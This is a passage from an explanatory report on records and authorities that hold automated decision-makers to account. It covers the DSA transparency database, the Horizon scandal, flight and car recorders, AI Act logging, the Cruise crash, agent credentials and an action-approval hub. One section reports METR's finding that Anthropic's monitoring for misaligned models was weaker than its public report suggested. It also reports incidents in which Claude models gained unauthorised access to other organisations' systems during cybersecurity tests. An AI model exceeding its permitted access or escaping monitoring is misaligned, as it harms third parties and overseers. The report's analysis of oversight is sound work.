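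The database isn't a transparency log. When a platform submits a statement, the Commission's server returns an identifier and a copy, but no inclusion proof. The daily download files come with SHA-1 checksums, which reveal a damaged download. But the Commission supplies both the file and the checksum, so it could replace both. According to the FAQ, the Commission's consistency checks may also affect the contents. Under the European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024), statements drop out of the search page after 180 days, and the download files go into cold storage after 18 months. The Commission has no obvious motive to doctor the platforms' records, so these weaknesses probably matter less than what the platforms submit.

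Researchers have found many problems with the DSA Transparency Database. In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues concluded that the database had improved transparency somewhat but that its structure left platforms a lot of discretion. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, examined 353 million records from the database's first 100 days. According to the summary of earlier research in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), platforms formally complied but left out many informative optional details, and their entries conflicted with their own periodic reports.

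Those reports give totals for the same moderation work, and since the second half of 2025 platforms have had to write them to a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports* notes that the categories now match those in the database, so a program can compare the two. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight platforms and 630 million statements from those six months. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, the two counts should agree:

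| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

YouTube's report contains about 176 times as many of these actions as the database does. For advertisements, YouTube's two counts nearly match, at 48.98 million and 48.25 million, so the company can evidently keep them consistent.

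The entries on automation have similar problems. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same mismatch in the newer data. X reported making almost all its decisions without automation, which they consider implausible because it made those decisions on the day the content appeared. X also labelled nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media.

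The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay", but some platforms submitted them late or went long stretches without submitting any. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days in the six months, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X's median delay was 30.9 days. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually submitted theirs on the day of the decision.

Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which of two conflicting counts is right. Possible causes of the conflict include errors, different counting methods and different readings of the law. They also couldn't detect an action that a platform left out of both records. They suggest validating the reports with software before publication and recording hashes of the submitted files. Hashes would stop a platform from quietly replacing a report after researchers criticised it, but a hashed report could still contradict the database.

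Even so, outsiders found these contradictions without a leak or a court order. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million statements from the database's first four months, concludes that researchers and civil society can use it despite its shortcomings.

Cases where the database led to a penalty are harder to find. X's entries are among the worst, but the Commission's first decision that a platform had broken the DSA was against X for other failings. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists these as a misleading blue checkmark, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. Germany's regulator has made preliminary findings against eBay that do cover the statements of reasons, but it opened that case after user complaints, its own investigations and evidence from a French authority. The European Commission's *Workshop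 on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* says that officials met the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the database and the reports.

Individual users have done better. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 percent. Independent settlement bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

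The people who appealed didn't need the public database, because they had received their own notices and had somewhere to complain. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case, so the reversal rate doesn't mean that 30 percent of all decisions were wrong. The 165 million appeals over two years are also fewer than the statements added to the database in eight days at the current rate. A benefits agency that offered notices and appeals but no log would correct some mistakes in the same way, but errors affecting people who didn't appeal would remain uncorrected.

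### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The accused in the Horizon scandal could defend themselves in court but couldn't get at the evidence. The British Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches and had to cover any shortfall. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and prosecuted many for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the system. The Post Office, which held the records and claimed the losses, also brought most of the prosecutions.

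Other prosecutors used the system's figures too. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support.

English law made the figures hard to challenge. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts went back to presuming that a machine had worked unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. A subpostmaster could see the shortfall on the screen, but the evidence of faults was in error logs and technical records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled.

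In December 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years, and that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with the system. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without waiting for individual appeals. The statute didn't cover the benefits department's prosecutions, which the department is reviewing separately.

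Reform of the evidence rules has moved more slowly. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software. A public inquiry has made recommendations, which the government tracks on a dashboard last updated on 13 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026).

A log could have exposed the remote changes if every branch terminal had signed each transaction with a key that Fujitsu didn't hold, sent it to a log run by somebody else and kept the receipt. If an engineer had then altered a transaction in the central accounts, the accounts would no longer have matched the log. An inserted transaction would have lacked the branch's signature. The subpostmaster could have shown either discrepancy to a court without asking the Post Office for anything.

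The same log would not have protected against a bug in the terminal. If the software had recorded one delivery of cash twice, the terminal would have signed both entries, and the prosecution could even have used the valid proofs to help convince a jury.

A shared log of known faults might have helped more than a log of transactions. Many subpostmasters recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else had such problems. If Fujitsu had been required to log each fault report on arrival, and defence lawyers could have read the log, a defendant could have looked for other branches with the same unexplained shortfall. That would have been the aggregate evidence Hicks recommends and could have rebutted the presumption. Somebody would still have had to force Fujitsu to log the reports, and a court would have had to take them seriously.

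### When detection deters

Publication is also supposed to prevent wrongdoing, on the theory that people behave better if they expect to get caught. Getting caught costs an operator little if nothing follows. A simple model multiplies the chances together:

$$\text{expected penalty} = P(\text{detection}) \times P(\text{sanction once detected}) \times \text{penalty}$$

Say the benefits agency saves 100 by not testing the program that reads payslips, and faces a penalty of 1,000 if a court punishes it for the resulting errors. Outsiders detect the problem half the time. If a sanction follows 30 percent of detections, the expected penalty is

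$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1000 = 150$$

This is more than the 100 the agency saves, so it should pay for the tests. If a sanction follows only 10 percent of detections, the expected penalty is

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 50$$

and the agency comes out ahead by skipping them. The two options break even when the chance of a sanction is 20 percent.

Suppose the agency adopts a log that lets outsiders detect every such problem. If the chance of a sanction after detection is still 10 percent, the expected penalty rises to 100, only equal to the saving. Leaving detection at 50 percent and raising the chance of a sanction to 30 percent would deter more, because the expected penalty would be 150. Certificate authorities take their logs seriously partly because a browser maker can stop trusting their certificates without going to court, as Google did with Symantec.

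A larger penalty has the same effect in the formula. The DSA allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) repeats this limit in a case about scam advertisements. But a fine on a public agency mostly moves public money from one budget to another. An order to reopen every affected refusal might work better, because it would take away the agency's saving and pay the people who lost out.

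The model also leaves out delay, and in it the penalty falls on whoever made the choice. Twenty years passed between Horizon's introduction and the High Court's judgment, long enough for managers to retire or change jobs. Some of the professionals involved may still escape consequences. Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the board advising on compensation for Horizon's victims is worried that the regulators investigating the Post Office's lawyers lack the powers they need.

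## Recorders and files that only an authority may read

When a machine records its own behaviour, the recording usually isn't made public. An aircraft's recorder runs throughout every flight, and hardly anyone looks at the data while the flights go well. After a crash, an official body takes the recorder, works out what happened and publishes its findings.

The benefits agency could copy this. Its agent would record every run in a sealed store that neither the agent nor the agency's staff could edit. The benefits inspectorate would open the store after a complaint, or whenever it chose to check, and would decide how much to tell the public. The claimant would never see the record and would have to trust the inspectorate's account of it.

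### Flight recorders and accident investigators

Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, as Winfield, van Maris and colleagues recount in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Early recorders stored little more than the position of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements, including the autopilot's settings. A second recorder captures cockpit sound.

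Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders have limited memory and record over their oldest data. A flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours, but many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the entire incident. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also wanted Boeing's paperwork for an earlier repair, during which workers had opened the panel. The NTSB can subpoena documents, but nobody had written any for that work.

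*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) dates the first national agency for investigating air accidents to 1915. Investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They examine training, maintenance, management and regulation as well as the pilot, because an accident usually requires several defences to fail at once.

Aviation investigators don't try to assign blame. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from a major investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. A mechanic who forgot a bolt is more likely to admit it under that rule. US law is slightly different. The NTSB may not release cockpit audio, and courts may not admit its conclusions in a suit for damages, although they may admit the investigators' factual reports.

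The aviation rule is a poor fit for accountability, which includes the possibility of consequences. A benefits inspectorate under this rule could get the agency to fix the program that reads payslips, but the claimant couldn't use the inspectorate's file to win her back payment. The American arrangement would suit her better, because a tribunal could accept the inspectorate's factual finding that the payslips showed 1,490 and decide for itself who was at fault, while the caseworkers' interviews stayed confidential.

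National bodies also investigate only a small share of incidents. Staff in the English health service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, of which around 50,000 cause moderate to severe harm or death. Hospitals and airlines investigate most incidents themselves, in days or weeks, usually through a safety team separate from line management. A benefits agency could investigate routine complaints the same way, but the organisation under suspicion would then be reading its own recorder.

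### Recorders in cars

Cars can carry two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder helps show how a crash unfolded. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) shows whether the human or the software was driving. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, sets requirements for both.

| | Event data recorder | DSSAD, under the rules for automated lane keeping |
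|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Speed, braking, seat belts, airbags and the force of the impact | Each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure |
| How far back it goes | About 5 seconds before a crash | 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use, before it overwrites the oldest |
| Who may read it | In the EU, national authorities, for accident research and analysis. In the US, the car's owner, and others with the owner's consent or a court order | Whoever national or regional law allows |

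EU law also forbids the event data recorder to store anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. Authorities can therefore study how cars crash without building a file on each driver. The US treats the data as the owner's property, so the owner, who has the most at stake, can read it. Under the US rule, the claimant could demand the recording of her own case.

Winfield and colleagues draw on earlier research on automation to describe how human operators become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they could barely control. The DSSAD addresses this problem by recording requests to take over and the driver's response. Suppose the software asks the driver to take over at 10:04:10, the driver does so at 10:04:19, and the car crashes a second later. Without these entries, it would look as if the driver had simply driven into something. The entries don't show why the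 software made the request, and they contain no video, so an investigator who needs either has to get it from the manufacturer.

The UNECE rules require adequate protection against manipulation, such as deleting stored data. They don't require a design that would let an outsider detect manipulation if the protection failed. An investigator relies on the manufacturer's engineering and on whoever approved it.

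### A black box for robots

Winfield and Jirotka argued in 2017 that robots should carry something similar, called an ethical black box. Winfield and colleagues explain the need with an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders aimlessly. She recovers, and her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm. They depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out, and the manufacturer may have neither the data nor the staff to investigate.

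The draft standard by Winfield and colleagues specifies what the recorder should store. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest record what the sensors detected, what the software told the motors to do, what the motors did, and what the robot decided. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The designers also want the robot to use the recording to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they concede that this would break the one-way rule.

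Almost every useful field in a robot data record is optional. The record must contain the robot's time and a checksum, but a manufacturer can leave out the sensor readings, the robot's decision and the reason for it. A care robot could therefore comply with the draft even if its records couldn't answer the family's questions.

The checksum is weak evidence too that a record is unaltered. The draft specifies a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash, which would reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. The draft also leaves room for only eight hexadecimal characters in the checksum, which hold 32 bits. That looks like a mistake in a first version, which Winfield and colleagues published to invite comments. The weak checksum would matter less if an investigator took the recorder straight after the accident, before anybody had a reason to edit its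 records.

When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest record. This works for an accident that somebody notices within hours, such as the woman's fall. But if the benefits agency's recorder had room for 100,000 decisions and the agency made 10,000 a day, the recorder would overwrite the housing refusal after ten days, probably before the claimant had found someone to help her appeal.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

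The AI Act applies the same general design to software. It classes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk, so it would cover the benefits agent. Three of its articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.
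- Article 19 requires the provider, which is the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 specifies which fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For a benefits decision, the agency and its supplier would have to decide for themselves whether "events" include the figure that another program read off a payslip.

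Under the Act, an authority can demand the logs from the provider if it gives its reasons, and it must keep trade secrets confidential. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not cover the logs, but it is the closest the Act comes to aviation's practice of leaving wreckage undisturbed.

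None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. An ordinary file on the agency's server, with no hashes, signatures or outside copy, would satisfy them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance, but an agency that edits its own file is not an unauthorised third party. The articles don't give the public access to the logs either. The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, much of it public, but it contains descriptions of the systems, not their logs.

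These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The delay covers all three logging articles. High-risk AI in products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to VdA, another law firm. Until the duties apply, national law and the agency's own practices determine whether anyone can recover the record of an automated refusal.

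### The Cruise crash

After a robotaxi crash in San Francisco, an authority with the power to demand the recording heard the operator's account first. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

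The car's cameras and sensors recorded all of this, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. But the company told journalists only that a human driver had caused the collision and that its car had braked hard. That day it also met city officials, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. At these meetings, Cruise staff played the video, or tried to, but didn't mention the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

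The DMV said the footage it saw in the meeting ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to show the entire video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The firm didn't find that they had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

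The omission came out because another agency told the DMV about the dragging. The DMV then asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

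Cruise later paid fines of \$112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services in driverless cars, and \$1.5 million to NHTSA. It paid another \$500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small compared with the more than \$10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines, and the DMV had suspended them within 22 days of the crash, without waiting for a court.

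The recorder worked, and so did the power to compel evidence once somebody used it. But the DMV had no reason to demand more footage while it believed it had seen all of it, and it might have gone on believing that if Cruise had given every agency the same incomplete account. A transparency log might not have done better, since nobody would put footage of an injured woman on a public list. A simpler remedy would be to require the operator to hand over the raw recording after every injury, including a fixed number of minutes before and after the impact, so that the authority doesn't have to know what to ask for.

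The benefits inspectorate could be misled in the same way. The agency might answer a complaint with a summary that truthfully stated that the agent had compared the claimant's income with the limit. The inspectorate would need the payslips and the complete record of the run to find the misread figure.

### METR's access to Anthropic's files

AI companies have begun to let outsiders read unpublished files. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic removes some passages from the risk assessments of its models before publishing them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend.

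Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in October, using the internal version of the report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

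So even a member of the public who read the published report carefully would have formed too favourable a view, and only someone with confidential access could correct it. This is good evidence for letting an authority read closed files, and a reason to be wary of published versions, because the operator chooses what to remove. The public still can't see the examples, so it has to rely on METR's judgment of how bad they are.

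Under the restrictive terms, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the publication process. But they worked only from the company's internal report, without the deeper access that Anthropic announced that month. Their position was like that of a regulator who has read Cruise's private write-up of the crash but hasn't watched the video.

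METR's other reviews contain similar discrepancies. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. Anthropic's August report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate but left out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk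 from the July models was low, and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

For a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR staff worked inside the company and saw far more than the public did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, unlike Cruise's regulators on 3 October.

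### Strengths and weaknesses of a closed record

A closed record can hold things that a public one can't. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Inspectors under weapons treaties work on a similar basis. An authority can also employ people who understand what they are reading. The claimant's hashes can prove that her payslips reached the agency, but an inspector can open the payslip reader's code and see why it produced 1,940.

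The third strength is the power to compel, which accident investigators and the DMV have but METR lacks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

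METR's later reviews count somewhat against the charge of capture, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate in public. But an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers would have been harsher without those ties. Money is the easier part to control. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for assessing Anthropic's research, though it did accept free use of the company's models. A law giving the evaluator a right of entry would address the rest of Gyges's objection better than any promise from the company. Even the NTSB relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help during its investigations, but they can't exclude it from one.

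Staffing is a harder limit. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. An inspectorate with five inspectors who each read 20 files a day would see 1 percent of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily decisions. A random sample of that size would be enough to find widespread faults, but the inspectors would have only a 1 percent chance of opening any given claimant's file. Claimants therefore also need a right to complain.

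The authority also depends on the operator to find the right files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, an omission the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from seven months earlier. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's request thus helped uncover the fourth incident before METR had read anything, but if Anthropic had overlooked the transcripts again, METR probably wouldn't have known they existed.

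Authorities can reduce this dependence by collecting evidence themselves. Air accident investigators take the recorder from the wreckage instead of waiting for a summary from the airline. EU regulators can retest cars already on the market, as Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues note in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024). The benefits inspectorate could file invented claims with known incomes and check how the agent read the payslips. Defendants in the Horizon cases had no such independent evidence.

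An authority with complete files may still say little about them, which Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, regards as a basic problem for AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. The objection is weaker in aviation, where investigators share methods refined over a century and a reader can be fairly confident that another competent team would have reached a similar finding. It barely applies to the claimant's payslips, which any two inspectors would read the same way. But two expert teams might well disagree about whether a company's monitoring would catch a misaligned model, and other researchers would need the evidence to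 judge between them.

Official files can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. Winfield and colleagues searched the US workplace safety regulator's accident list for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. Another federal body had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. Some of the difference may come from how officials worded the entries, but a worker who relied on the list would still have underestimated the danger.

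The usual way to stop an authority from withholding its findings is to require it to publish them by a fixed date, but this works only if somebody can enforce the requirement. International aviation rules call for a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise for a statement on each anniversary of the accident. In March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Searchers recovered both recorders within days. Three years later, the Chinese authorities had not published a final report.

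## Authorities that certify or approve an action in advance

Some authorities certify a record's date, vouch for whoever is about to act, or decide whether an action may go ahead. They get involved earlier than accident investigators and inspectors, who usually open a record after something has gone wrong. An authority with the power to approve actions can stop a wrong action, which a log can only expose.

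### Dates signed by an authority

The simplest such body is a time-stamping authority, which signs statements that particular data existed at a particular time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies the standard way to do this. The agency sends the hash of its refusal, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and a reference to the policy it follows. The authority never sees the refusal and leaves the requester's identity out of the token. A token dated 3 March therefore shows that the refusal existed by then, but not who wrote it or whether the income in it is right.

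The time in a token is only as accurate as the authority's clock. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, their order is certain only if their times differ by more than two seconds. An authority can promise that the times in its tokens always reflect their true order.

Suppose that in May the agency changes the income in the refusal to 1,940 and finds a dishonest time-stamping authority. The authority writes 3 March in the time field, picks an unused serial number and signs. The token is valid, and the claimant can't tell it from an honest one. This standard doesn't link tokens to each other, and serial numbers must be unique but needn't be consecutive. Linked time-stamps would make backdating much harder, because other clients would hold certificates from the same day.

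A thief who steals the authority's key can backdate tokens in the same way. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, even genuine ones. They suggest keeping an audit trail of every token, which could help separate genuine tokens from backdated ones, but this doesn't protect against the authority itself if only the authority holds the trail. Their alternative is to get tokens from two authorities, so that the agency would have to corrupt both.

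### Credentials for AI agents

Time-stamps are also useful when someone steals the agency's signing key. If the theft happens in June, a time-stamp from March shows that an older signature is genuine. To decide which signatures to trust, a tribunal needs to know when the key stopped being valid, and the authority that issues credentials is responsible for providing that date. A credential, such as a website certificate, is a signed statement about the holder of a key, and the issuer can revoke it.

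Many AI agents don't have credentials of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes people giving agents their personal or work passwords, which makes it hard to tell who did what. If the benefits agent logged in as a caseworker, the case system would show that the caseworker had stopped the payment. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who gets hold of them.

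Some proposals would include more information in the credential. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends short-lived identities tied to facts that others can verify, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. Systems would check the identity at every critical operation, so an agent with altered code would fail. The benefits agency's credential would also have to cover the agent's written instructions.

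In *AgentDID* (2026), a qualified issuer checks an agent's claims about itself and signs them. The sample credential gives an agent a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a test of planning and tool use. The claimant couldn't tell from that score whether the agent reads payslips correctly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an identity credential establishes who is acting and under what authority, but evidence of reliability has to come from elsewhere. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards in this area, reports that no current credential scheme can verify whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning.

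The technical standards for credentials are mature, but nobody is in a position to issue them to agents everywhere. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, compare this to website certificates before Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority that became almost universal. Agents have no equivalent, and no single party has the funding or authority to create one. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. The OpenID Foundation (2026) likewise attributes many of the risks to how organisations manage trust, including weak revocation procedures, rather than to the cryptography.

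Revoking a credential is difficult because its issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. Reid and colleagues report that decentralised systems therefore let credentials expire quickly, which works badly for long-running agents. Suppose someone hijacks the benefits agent just after it renews its credential, and other systems check only the expiry time. At 10,000 decisions a day, the hijacked agent could make another 10,000 decisions if the credential lasts a day, about 417 if it lasts an hour, and about 35 if it lasts five minutes. But with five-minute credentials, a short outage at the issuer would stop the agent.

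Governments are still working out the basics of agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper, NIST asked the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate working methods. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US government agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

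### A hub that approves each action

Even a perfect credential would not prevent the benefits agent from stopping the wrong person's payments, because it establishes only who is acting, not whether the action is justified. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes checking the justification for each high-risk action, an approach modelled on how institutions already treat doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence.

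In this design, the agent can plan however it likes but has no power to carry out the actions that the scheme covers. It has to go through a hub:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects attestations, which are signed statements that a condition holds. Each comes from a separate source, such as a licensing body, and contains the request's identifier and an expiry time.
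3. The hub checks each signature against a public key that it registered in advance. It also checks that every attestation has the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the attested facts. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a signed token that allows only that action. Otherwise it refuses.

The agent carries attestations but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the source's key. It also can't reuse one from an earlier request, because the identifier would be wrong. The rule involves no judgement by a language model, so anyone with the same facts can apply it and get the same answer.

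In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, a rule lets an agent release new software only if the software has passed its tests, the tests cover at least 80 percent of the code, at least two reviewers have approved it, and nobody has found a serious security flaw. A rule can also require an earlier action. For some patients, the hub approves a prescription only if it has already issued a receipt for the release of their medical records.

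The hub adds each decision and the original attestations to a tamper-evident log. An investigator can later check the signatures, reapply the rule and see which source supplied a false fact. As with any log, this depends on outsiders holding earlier tree heads.

The software is a proof of concept that has been public since May 2026. Salfeld-Nebgen illustrates it with examples of software releases and prescriptions but gives no measurements of its speed or of how many errors it prevents.

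### Stopping a benefit payment

Suppose the claimant won her appeal and now receives housing support. Some months later she uploads new payslips for 1,490 a month. The agent again reads them as 1,940 and proposes to stop her payments. The agency should require at least three attestations, all from outside the agency:

| Source | What it attests | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | The household's income last month, from employers' payroll returns | A misread payslip |
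| Postal service | The date on which it delivered a warning letter | Stopping the money before she can object |
| Appeals tribunal | Whether she has an appeal open | Cutting her off while a tribunal is considering the case |

The rule might be

$$\text{income} > 1800, \quad \text{days since warning} \geq 14, \quad \text{open appeals} = 0$$

with all three conditions required. The tax authority signs an income of 1,490. The postal service confirms that it delivered the warning 20 days ago, and the tribunal has no open appeal. All the signatures are valid, but 1,490 is below the limit, so the hub refuses and the payments continue. A transparency log would have recorded the misread 1,940 faithfully, and the claimant would have had to appeal again.

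The attestations also need to identify the case. Salfeld-Nebgen's sample attestations contain the request's identifier and facts such as "tests passed", but don't identify the software or patient concerned. If the benefits agent sent the tax authority another household's number by mistake, the reply would give the wrong household's income, even though its request identifier and signature were valid. The hub should record the case number when the agent declares its intent, and reject any attestation with a different one. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which addresses a similar problem, requires the agent to specify the proposed action in full before it can receive permission.

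The hub would help less with a first refusal, because blocking the refusal would still leave the claimant without money until somebody granted the claim. It can protect existing payments only if the agent has no other way to stop them, such as a password for the case database.

### Four ways to get past the hub

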